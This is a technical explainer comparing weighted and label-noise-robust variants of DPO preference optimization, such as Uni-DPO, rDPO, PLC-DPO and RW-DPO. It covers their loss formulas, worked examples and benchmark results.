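PACMR-DPO needs a trial step and a second batch of data to adjust its weights. It takes less computation to recompute each pair's weight from the policy's current probabilities, using a formula chosen in advance. Uni-DPO works this way, and Peng and colleagues found that it adds only about 0.001% to the total computation of plain DPO. They first released the method in June 2025 as Omni-DPO and presented it under its current name at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

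Any such formula has to take a position on pairs with low margins, which may be either mislabelled or not yet learned.

### The Uni-DPO loss

The loss on one pair has two weights and an added likelihood term:

L = −w_qual × w_perf × log σ(m) + λ L_NLL.

The implicit margin m differs slightly from DPO's because Peng and colleagues divide each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. This makes the log-ratios much smaller, so they set β between 2 and 10 instead of around 0.1.

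The quality weight, w_qual = σ(η(S_w − S_l)), depends on the two responses' external scores and stays fixed throughout training. Peng and colleagues set η to 0.7.

The performance weight changes at every step. It depends on G, the gap between the policy's average log-probabilities for the two responses:

G = β { log π(y_w|x) / |y_w| − log π(y_l|x) / |y_l| },

w_perf = [1 − σ(G − τ)]^γ.

Here |y| is the number of tokens, γ is 3, and τ is a threshold between 0.8 and 2.0. The weight is close to 1 when the policy clearly favours the rejected response, and close to 0 when G is well above the threshold.

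The likelihood term L_NLL equals −log π(y_w|x) / |y_w| if the chosen response meets two conditions, and zero otherwise. The policy must give it a lower probability than the reference model does, and its score must be at least 3.2, the median for chosen responses in the text data. DPO needs this help because it only widens the gap between two responses. The chosen response can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The coefficient λ is 0.001 for text and 0.2 for mathematics. (The paper's pseudocode has a sign function where the formula has the first condition. Taken literally, it would push a good response's probability back down once it exceeded the reference model's.)

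### Why the performance weight leaves out the reference model

The performance weight adapts the focal loss, developed in 2017 for object detection. Easy background regions far outnumber objects in that task, so the focal loss reduces the weight of easy examples by multiplying each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. At γ = 3, the multiplier is 0.125 for p = 0.5 and 0.001 for p = 0.9.

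Peng and colleagues first used (1 − σ(m))^γ, the direct equivalent for DPO. Here m = G − G_ref, where G_ref is the gap G computed with the reference model. The weight therefore depends only on how much the policy has improved on the reference model, however well that model already separated the pair. Suppose the reference model separates a pair well, with G_ref = 4, and the policy hasn't yet changed. The margin is 0 and the weight is 0.125, the same as for a pair that neither model can separate, so training keeps widening a gap that is already wide. Replacing G_ref with a fixed τ of 0.8 reduces the weight to 0.00006.

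The change also helps when the reference model favours the rejected response. With G_ref = −4 and G = −1, the policy still favours that response, but the direct version gives the pair a weight of only 0.0001, as if the policy had learned it. The new version gives 0.63. However, the pair has little influence, because the weight multiplies a loss that still contains m, which is 3 here.

When Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the direct version produced frequent large spikes in gradient size, and the new version was much smoother. They had added length normalization at the same time, so this comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

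### Four pairs

The performance weight depends on the policy, and Peng and colleagues let the gradient pass through it instead of applying a stop-gradient. Leaving out β and the likelihood term, the push towards the chosen response is

w_qual × w_perf × [σ(−m) − γ σ(G − τ) log σ(m)].

The second part in the brackets comes from the changing weight. It is always positive, because log σ(m) is negative.

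The table applies this to four pairs, with β = 2, τ = 0.8 and a reference model that favours neither response, so m = G. High-quality pairs have a score gap of 2.5 and low-quality pairs 0.25. A pair with m = 0 is one the policy has not learned, and a pair with m = 2 is one it has. The DPO column uses the same length-normalized margin.

| Pair | w_qual | w_perf | Uni-DPO push (share) | DPO push (share) |
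|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, not learned | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.320 (60%) | 0.50 (40%) |
| Low quality, not learned | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.204 (38%) | 0.50 (40%) |
| High quality, learned | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.004 (1%) | 0.12 (10%) |
| Low quality, learned | 0.54 | 0.012 | 0.003 (1%) | 0.12 (10%) |

The performance weight matters far more than the quality weight. An unlearned pair influences training about 74 times as much as a learned pair of the same quality, compared with 4 times in DPO. A high-quality pair has only 1.6 times the influence of a low-quality one. The quality weight reduces the influence of uncertain pairs but doesn't filter them out, although Peng and colleagues describe it as a filter. An exact tie gets a weight of 0.5, and the widest possible gap on a five-point scale, 4 points, gets 0.94. The weight falls below 0.5 only when the outside scores contradict the label.

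Much of the push comes from the gradient through the weight. With a stop-gradient, the first pair's push would be 0.14 instead of 0.32.

The likelihood term is very small in the text experiments. For the first pair, the preference part of the loss multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's average log-probability by β × 0.32 = 0.64, and the likelihood term adds 0.001 to that multiplier. In the mathematics experiments it adds 0.2, which is substantial.

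### Quality weights and overfitting

A quality weight on its own can make training concentrate on pairs the policy has already learned. Suppose the policy has learned 900 high-quality pairs, each with a margin of 2, but has not yet learned 100 low-quality pairs, each with a margin of 0. In plain DPO, the learned pairs supply 68% of the total gradient weight. Multiplying by the quality weight raises their share to 77%, and then applying the performance weight as well lowers it to 16%.

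Peng and colleagues looked for this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback. On held-out pairs, the correlation between the score gap and the trained model's margin was only 0.08, so the score gap barely indicated whether the model had learned the preference. When they used the quality weight alone, the training loss kept falling, but the held-out loss fell and then rose, the usual sign of overfitting. With both weights, the held-out loss fell throughout.

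The figure has no curve for plain DPO, which may also overfit on this data, so it doesn't show that the quality weight made overfitting worse. The two held-out losses are also on different scales, roughly 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.18 to 0.23, apparently because the second includes the performance weight. That weight shrinks as the policy learns a pair, which by itself lowers the reported loss. Benchmark scores are better evidence that the performance weight helps.

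### Results and ablations

The main text results come from AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.8% |
| | Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 23.4% | 23.9% |
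| Llama-3-8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 43.7% | 44.7% | 47.2% |
| | Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 33.8% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | AlpacaEval 2 | – | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| | Arena-Hard | – | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | – | 20.9% | 25.8% |
| | Arena-Hard | – | 39.5% | 43.5% |

Uni-DPO scored higher than SimPO in every comparison on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but some of the differences are small enough to be noise. The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.2 to 1.8 points, and the 95% interval on Arena-Hard is about 2 points either way. The gains were less consistent on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed precise instructions. Under strict scoring, the Llama base model scored 38.1% with Uni-DPO and 40.5% with DPO.

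Peng and colleagues also point out that their Gemma model beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on Arena-Hard by 6.7 points. That version of Claude dates from February 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The comparison with SimPO on the same starting model is more informative.

Uni-DPO uses outside scores that DPO and SimPO ignore, so the source of those scores could explain part of its advantage. For the Llama base model, replacing GPT-4's scores with those of the open model Qwen2.5-72B barely changed the Arena-Hard result (from 23.9% to 24.2%). For a second version of the Instruct data, Uni-DPO reached 40.6% with scores from GPT-4o and 37.5% with scores from a smaller reward model. SimPO reached 36.5%, so most of Uni-DPO's advantage there depended on the stronger judge.

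Peng and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Full Uni-DPO | 23.8% | 47.2% |
| Without the quality weight | 19.7% | 44.7% |
| Without the performance weight | 22.1% | 44.2% |
| Without length normalization | 5.2% | 47.0% |
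| Without the likelihood term | 22.4% | 46.2% |

Removing either weight lowered the win rate by 1.7 to 4.1 points. These drops measure each weight's contribution more fairly than the 8-point gain over DPO on the base model, because the DPO baseline lacked length normalization. Length normalization mattered most for that model. Without it, preference training did not improve results on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, though it still raised IFEval scores. Peng and colleagues suggest that the base model's probabilities for chosen responses were too low and unstable to provide a good signal. The drops from removing the likelihood term are small enough to be noise, as expected with λ at 0.001. The weights also shrink the average update, so a full comparison would have to rule out a learning-rate effect.

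Uni-DPO also did better than DPO and SimPO in mathematics. Over eight benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 42.1% with DPO, 45.7% with SimPO and 49.5% with Uni-DPO. But almost half of the 7.5-point gain over DPO comes from nine more correct answers on two of the benchmarks, which are short competition papers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 51.6%, 53.7% and 56.8%, and the reinforcement-learning method PPO also reached 56.8%.

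The mathematics data suited a method that emphasizes hard pairs. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Peng and colleagues discarded the problems it never solved. They kept only pairs in which the chosen solution had the correct final answer and a reward model also scored it higher, so a low margin seldom means a wrong label. The larger likelihood term may also have contributed, since imitating correct solutions already worked well for the 7-billion-parameter model. RAFT, which trains on a model's own best solutions, averaged 53.5%, two points more than DPO.

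### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

*WPO* (2024) introduced weighted preference optimization for a different purpose, which is to make training on existing data more like reinforcement learning, where new responses are sampled from the policy during training. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, often from other models, and as the policy changes, those responses become less like its own. A preference between two responses that the policy would never write may not teach it much about the ones it does write.

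The derivation starts from a thought experiment. Imagine drawing two responses from the current policy and keeping the draw only when it matches a labelled pair in the dataset. The policy would produce each labelled pair with a frequency proportional to the product of its two responses' probabilities. Weighting the existing pairs by that product gives the same result without drawing anything:

L = −w(x, y_w) × w(x, y_l) × log σ(m).

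The raw probability of a long response is far too small to use as a weight. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. In its basic form, WPO therefore sets w(x, y) to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 here. The pair's weight is the product of the two responses' means, so it is 0.64 if both means are 0.8, and 0.32 if the rejected response's mean is 0.4 instead.

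Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels doesn't change WPO's weight, so the weight gives no information about whether the label is right or whether the policy has learned the pair. WPO can also give less weight to the most useful examples, since an excellent response from a stronger model may be one that the policy would rarely write.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that these weights don't correct properly for the difference between the dataset and the policy. A standard correction divides the policy's probability of producing a response by the original source's probability of producing it. If both produce a response often, the ratio is near 1, because the dataset already contains it often enough. WPO leaves out the denominator and so counts such responses twice, once through their frequency in the data and once through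 their weight. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in the paper's own experiments, so the weights may be useful for a reason other than the one in the derivation.

A later test on speech was less favourable to WPO. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a 300-million-parameter speech model to prefer human recordings to its own output. WPO should reduce this kind of mismatch, since the chosen responses come from outside the model. Before training, a speech recognizer got 3.87% of the words in the model's speech wrong. At β = 0.1, the error rate rose to 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. At β = 0.01, it rose to 29.78% after DPO and 25.57% after WPO. Two methods that treat the chosen and rejected responses separately, APO-zero and NCA, stayed between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings. DPO and WPO also lowered the probability of the human recordings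 at both settings, so multiplying DPO's loss by a weight evidently didn't remove that weakness. These are single runs on one small speech model, so they don't overturn the results on text.

### Changing β and adding a target margin

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, adjusted β instead of the weight. They found that the best value of β depends on how informative the pairs are, and proposed setting it separately for each batch:

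β_batch = β₀ [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)].

M̄ is the batch's average implicit margin, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets how strongly β responds to the difference between them. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, β is 0.13 for a batch with M̄ = 1.5 and 0.07 for a batch with M̄ = 0.5.

A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss flattens out, so the method allows larger changes for batches that the policy separates poorly, though not necessarily faster ones. For a pair with a margin of 0.5 at the original β, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.07 reduces the immediate gradient by 23%. For a pair with a margin of 1.5, raising β to 0.13 reduces it by 11%. The two batches differ mostly in how long the gradient continues to move the policy.

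Averaging over a batch makes β less sensitive to single outliers, and Wu and colleagues also filter outliers directly. The probability of keeping a pair follows a bell curve centred on M₀, so a pair two standard deviations from the centre is about 14% as likely to be selected as one at the centre. This removes pairs from both extremes, including pairs the policy has already learned and pairs whose labels it strongly contradicts, even when those labels are correct.

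*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) introduced γ-PO, which gives each pair its own target margin γ_i:

L = −log σ(m − γ_i).

This γ_i is unrelated to the exponent in Uni-DPO. The formula works with DPO's implicit reward or SimPO's. The push becomes σ(γ_i − m), which falls to one half only when the margin reaches its target. The method sets higher targets for pairs that the policy already separates clearly and lower ones for ambiguous pairs, on the view that a small margin often reflects an unreliable label.

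For example, a pair with a margin of 2 might get a target of 1.5, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 a target of 0.3. The first pair's push rises from 0.12 to 0.38, and the second's only from 0.45 to 0.52. The targets therefore reduce the ratio of the ambiguous pair's push to the clear pair's from almost 4 to about 1.4. But a target has little effect on a strongly contradicted pair. At a margin of −2, the push is already 0.88, and a target of zero doesn't change it.

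γ-PO and Uni-DPO therefore move the emphasis in opposite directions. γ-PO keeps training on pairs that the policy ranks correctly, which limits the influence of doubtful labels but risks the overfitting that Peng and colleagues wanted to prevent. Uni-DPO almost stops training on those pairs and spends the effort on the ones the policy still gets wrong. Cleaner labels favour the second approach.

### Weights inside a response

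A rejected response usually contains plenty of good text, such as correct calculations before a mistake, and DPO lowers the probability of all of it. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each token of the rejected response its own weight. It computes the gradient that would make the token more likely and takes its dot product with two others, the gradient that would make the paired chosen response more likely and the average of such chosen-response gradients over the whole dataset. The larger product is the token's score s_t, and its weight is σ(−s_t / max|s|), where max|s| is the largest absolute score in that response. The weight can be as low as 0.27 for a token whose gradient points strongly in the same direction as those of good responses, and as high as 0.73 for one whose gradient points the opposite way. A token with a score of zero gets 0.5, so the method also weakens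 the penalty on rejected responses as a whole. Like Uni-DPO's quality weight, the token weights stay fixed throughout training. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 209,000 pairs, GAW-PO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.97 points higher than DPO's and 0.65 higher than that of the best competing method. The advantage over DPO grew at low values of β, where DPO's results deteriorated sharply and GAW-PO's continued to improve.

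### Unreliable weights early in training

Every implicit margin starts at zero, so β-DPO's filter initially selects pairs at random, and a direct focal weight is the same for every pair. After a few updates the margins differ, but mostly because of which batches came first and which responses resemble the ones in those batches.

Uni-DPO's performance weight differs between pairs from the first step because it compares the policy's own probabilities without subtracting the reference model's. At that point, it reflects how probable each response is under the starting model. With τ = 0.8, a pair with G = −1.5 begins with a weight of 0.75 and one with G = 1.5 begins with 0.04, a 20-fold difference before the policy has learned any preferences. A low G may mean that the model needs to learn the preference, or only that the chosen response has unusual vocabulary or formatting.

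Cho and colleagues begin PLC-DPO with a warm-up of plain DPO, which gives the margins time to become informative. The warm-up can't be too long, because margins stop being informative once the policy has memorized much of its training data, as probably happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### When the policy's errors set its weights

Recomputing the weights also creates a feedback loop, because each update changes the weights that the next one uses. The loop's effect on a model's mistaken ranking depends on whether the weight rises or falls with the margin.

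The first case is a weight that rises with the margin m, such as w = σ(m), the simplest relative of FocalPO's weight. Suppose a pair is correctly labeled, but updates from other pairs push its margin down at a constant rate c, measured on the same scale as the pair's own upward push. In plain DPO, the pair's push is σ(−m), which grows as the margin falls, so the margin settles where σ(−m) = c. For c = 0.2, that margin is about 1.4.

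With the weight and a stop-gradient, the push becomes σ(m)σ(−m), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin m is zero and shrinks as m moves away from zero in either direction. At c = 0.2, a margin that starts at zero still rises to 0.96. But if a few unlucky batches take it below −0.96, the push is too weak to bring it back and the margin keeps falling. If c is above 0.25, the margin falls from any starting point. The policy then abandons a correct label that plain DPO would have preserved. It would also abandon a flipped label, which is the reason for using such a weight.

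A weight that falls as the margin rises has the opposite danger, because it gives errors in the data more influence. In plain DPO, a pair with a margin of −2 has 1.8 times the push of a pair at zero. In Uni-DPO, with the settings used for the four pairs, it has 2.8 times the push if the two pairs are of equal quality. The quality weight can offset this only partly. If the pair at −2 has a score gap of 0.25 and the pair at zero has a gap of 2.5, the ratio falls to 1.8, the same as in plain DPO.

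The quality weight protects much better when the outside scores disagree with the label. If the judge scores the rejected response 2.5 points higher, w_qual is 0.15 and the contradicted pair's push drops from 0.57 to 0.15. The scores and labels can disagree like this only if they come from different sources. When one judge supplies both, as in UltraFeedback, the weight can't correct the judge's mistakes because they appear in both.

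One way to weaken the loop is to use the change in a margin instead of its current value. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) first trains a temporary model on the full dataset, then drops every pair whose margin was negative in the starting model and became more negative during that training. If a pair's margin moves from −2 to −1, the model is learning that pair slowly. If it moves from −2 to −3, the rest of the dataset has outweighed the pair's own updates. This makes a wrong label more likely, although a correct label for an unusual preference could produce the same pattern.

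Ru and colleagues report average gains of 3.4% in length-controlled win rate and 5.2% in raw win rate for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Those gains also reflect two other changes, mixing large and small margins within each batch and adding a loss term to widen small margins. A further filter is meant to remove some of the pairs whose margins stay small, but the formula as printed, 0.5[1 − tanh((x − τ)/γ)] for a margin of absolute size x, keeps those pairs and discards those with large margins. Anyone reusing the method should check the sign against the released code.

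## Discounting or reversing labels that look wrong

A weight between 0 and 1 can reduce the influence of a wrong label but can't reverse the label. Several methods instead train the policy partly or wholly towards the response marked as rejected. They need an estimate of how likely a label is to be wrong, and the simplest is a single flip rate ε for the whole dataset.

### One flip rate for every pair

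Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It softens every label by the same amount:

L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, pointed out that this loss is biased. Averaged over noisy labels, it doesn't equal the DPO loss on clean ones. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

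L_rDPO = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If we leave out β as before, the push towards the chosen response is σ(−m) − ε for cDPO and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. The table uses ε = 0.2.

| Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1.39 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

cDPO stops pushing at a margin of ln 4 = 1.39 and pulls larger margins back. rDPO never stops, and its push never falls below 0.33.

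The loss pushes harder when labels are less reliable, but the extra push cancels out when labels conflict. Suppose ten annotators label the same pair and two of the labels are flipped. The eight correct labels each push the margin up by σ(−m) + 0.33, and the two flipped ones each push it down by σ(m) + 0.33. The total is 10σ(−m), the same as ten clean labels would give under DPO.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the effects of wrong labels can cancel only across similar pairs. If the policy can fit each pair separately, nothing cancels and the rDPO loss has no minimum. At ε = 0.2, the loss keeps falling by about 1/3 for each unit increase in the margin.

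cDPO has a different weakness. In the example used for PACMR-DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered plain DPO's target margin from 2.20 to 1.05. cDPO lowers it further, to 0.59, because it shrinks a margin that the noise has already shrunk. It protects against overconfidence but doesn't undo the noise. rDPO aims for 2.20, at the price of more variable estimates. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues show that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

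They tested the losses by training GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 after DPO, 0.83 after cDPO and 0.99 after rDPO. The rDPO score matched that of DPO trained on clean labels. The theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice developers have to tune it on held-out data.

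### Discounting without a flip rate

Dr. DPO avoids choosing a flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaced the average of the pairs' losses with

L = −β′ log mean[σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where β′ is a new setting, separate from β. The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity over the data. At the default β′ = 1, the weight is simply σ(m) divided by its average, so pairs with margins of −2 and +2 have equal pushes. In plain DPO, the pair at −2 has more than seven times the push of the other. This also explains why Dr. DPO and a fixed weight of σ(m) performed almost equally well in the tests of PACMR-DPO.

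The name stands for "distributionally robustifying". Distributionally robust methods normally train on the least favourable mix of data within some distance of the original. Wu and colleagues also describe theirs as a worst-case method, but their formula uses the mix on which the policy already fits the labels best, so labels that the policy disagrees with get less weight.

They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH. With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO and 57.1% for rDPO. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses was 61.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO and 53.5% for rDPO. With no labels flipped, Dr. DPO's ranking accuracy was much higher, at 66.2%, but its win rate was lower, at 56.7%. The win rate evidently depends on more than how well the policy learned the labels.

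*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the robust approach to the preference probabilities. It starts with a noisy probability for each pair and argues that more data won't remove the uncertainty, since even one annotator can judge the same pair differently at different times.

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine discounting with filtering. They give each of N pairs a weight between 0 and 1 and require the weights to add up to a fixed share of N. They prove that the best weights under this rule are all 0 or 1, so the method amounts to dropping the pairs with the highest losses. It alternates between training the policy and choosing which pairs to drop, and it samples new responses to make up for the discarded prompts.

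The DPO loss is a poor guide to which pairs to drop while training is still under way. Suppose annotators prefer the better response 60% of the time and 30% of the labels are flipped. Even a perfectly trained DPO policy would give a correct label a probability of only 54% and a flipped one 46%. An error of 4 percentage points on each pair is enough to make their losses equal. Liang and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that its push is

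[4α / (1 + α)²] × σ(−m) × [1 + ασ(m)],

where α is at least 1. At α = 4, the push peaks at a margin of about −0.5 and falls towards 0.64 as the margin becomes more negative, whereas DPO's push keeps rising towards 1. They report that the win rate fell by no more than 4% with 40% of the labels flipped. ROPO can ignore a flipped pair but can't learn from it in reverse.

RE-PO (2026) can reverse labels that look wrong. Cho and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly estimates how likely each label is to be right and divides the pair's weight between the recorded direction and its opposite. For example, with a flip rate of 20% and a margin of −2, Bayes' rule gives the recorded label a 35% chance of being right. The method has no separate option for a tie because it considers only these two directions.

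### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO (August 2026) adds that option. PLC stands for "posterior label correction". Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute every pair's implicit margin m and apply a stop-gradient. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their running standard deviation to get a standardized margin z.
2. Give the pair three scores: log π_clean + z/0.55, log π_flip − z/0.55 and log π_tie − |z|/1.15, where the π values are the starting shares of the three states. Exponentiate the scores and rescale them to add up to 1.
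3. Use the resulting shares to mix three losses. The clean loss is DPO's −log σ(m), the flipped loss is −log σ(−m), and the tied loss is log(1 + exp|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero.
4. Combine this mixture with the plain DPO loss. The mixture's weight is γC, where C measures how far the largest share exceeds one third. It is 0 when the three shares are equal and 1 when one state has everything. The limit γ is 0 for the first 7% of training and then rises to 0.85.

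Suppose recent margins average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the starting shares are 80% clean, 10% flipped and 10% tied. (These shares are only for illustration.)

| Margin m | Standardized z | Clean | Flipped | Tied | DPO push | PLC-DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
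| 2.2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The policy agrees with the label of the pair with margin 0.2, but PLC-DPO treats the label as probably flipped and trains the policy slightly against it, because z compares the margin with the average rather than with zero. As the average margin grows during training, more pairs can fall into this group, regardless of how many labels are wrong. The method therefore limits training on pairs that the policy learns slowly, as well as pairs whose labels the policy contradicts.

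### PLC-DPO's own benchmark

Cho and colleagues compared each method with DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of a training dataset, a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a set of test prompts. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged the outputs. The table gives mean win rates, where 50 means equal to DPO.

| Training data | Cells | PLC-DPO | "rDPO" | ROPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO |
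|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 50.2 | 48.0 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| All cells | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 50.3 | 49.2 |

The "rDPO" column may not show results for Chowdhury's method, because Cho and colleagues cite a paper about controlling response length for rDPO when they list their baselines.

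PLC-DPO has the best overall mean, but nearly all of its advantage over DPO comes from two of the four datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-Golden. It lost to DPO in eight comparisons, all with Qwen2.5-7B trained on either Nectar-60k or ORPO-mix-40k. Seven of those losses were smaller than 3 points. The largest was a 41.2% win rate on MT-Bench, measured on only 80 prompts, so its standard error is more than 5 points. In a separate experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO also lost on two of seven test sets, scoring 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on 805 HH prompts. The HH result is too far below 50% to be explained by the number of prompts.

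PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew when labels in Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k were flipped and both methods were trained on the same noisy data. Its mean win rate against DPO on three test sets was about 50% with no added flips. With 30% of labels flipped, it rose to 72.3% on Nectar-60k and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. ROPO's win rate on Nectar-60k rose even more, from 25.9% to 69.3%, which suggests that its filter discards too much when the labels are good. Adding ties had a similar but smaller effect. When pairs of equally rated responses made up 30% of UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

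In an ablation on the small Qwen model, the full method averaged 59.0% over four test sets. Removing the flipped state lowered the average to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6%. Without the warm-up and the confidence gate, the average was 48.9%, slightly below DPO's.

### RW-DPO: a reliability weight for every pair

RW-DPO (October 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight w and sets the probability of the recorded label at

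wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

This is FA-DPO's formula with w = 1 − ε. But where FA-DPO predicts ε from features such as length, Luo and colleagues estimate w separately for each pair. A single label can't determine its own weight, because setting w to zero would explain away any disagreement with the policy. They therefore charge a penalty for distrust. With u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

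The penalty rises steeply at first, so a pair keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the policy agrees with its label or contradicts it only mildly. It later levels off, so the penalty for distrusting a label completely is only a fixed amount. Under suitable settings, the weight of a strongly contradicted pair can then fall to zero, which reverses the label.

In the language-model experiments, training proceeds like this:

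1. Run plain DPO for the first 7% of the updates.
2. Divide the margins in each batch by a robust estimate of their spread. Unlike PLC-DPO, the method doesn't subtract the average, so a negative z still means that the policy contradicts the label.
3. Hold the policy fixed and calculate each weight from z. Pairs with z above −0.85 keep a weight of 1.
4. Hold the weights fixed and update the policy, using the original margins.
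5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new batch. In the second epoch, every pair starts from the weight it had in the first.

With Luo and colleagues' settings, the weight settles at about 0.90 for z = −1, 0.64 for z = −2 and 0.57 for z = −3. It can't fall below 0.54, and a label reverses only when its weight is below one half, so RW-DPO reversed no labels in these experiments. But a label's push shrinks by more than its weight does. At an original margin of −2, a weight of 0.64 cuts the push from 0.88 to 0.07.

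### The limit on spotting flips

No method can reliably identify every flipped label, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. Let d be a pair's true margin, and suppose that flipped and unflipped labels are equally common. Luo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from one label is

1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, honest annotators pick the worse response 27% of the time when the reward gap d between the two responses is 1, and 5% of the time when it is 3. These labels look the same as flipped ones. A label that looks wrong may also reflect a real difference in people's preferences.

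Usually only a minority of labels are flipped, which makes reversing labels riskier. If 10% of labels are flipped and the true margin is 1, a label that favours the worse response has only a 23% chance of being flipped. At a margin of 3, the chance is 69%. Reversing every contradicted label would therefore do more harm than good among close pairs but help on balance among clear ones. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins on the order of log n, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. Annotators would almost never disagree at that margin.

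In simulations by Luo and colleagues, flipped labels were easier to detect in pairs with a clear preference. When flips occurred only at true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of them and less than 1% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels.

On a language model, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips but also flagged 11% to 13% of the other labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, its flags were right 24%, 40% and 50% of the time. Someone who knew the better response in every pair would do about as well, at 23%, 40% and 54%, if all the true margins were 1. Luo and colleagues prove that their method can recover clear flips, but the proof is for a linear model and doesn't cover the settings they used for language models.

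### Results with 10% to 30% of labels flipped

The language-model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. Luo and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and trained each method for two epochs with three random seeds. They supplied the true flip rate to cDPO and rDPO. They used the same Skywork reward model to compare each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

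| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

rDPO recovered about half of what DPO lost to the flips, and cDPO made the loss worse, as its double shrinking of the margins would suggest. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did as well with 30% of the labels flipped as with none. The difference between the two is far smaller than the variation between seeds.

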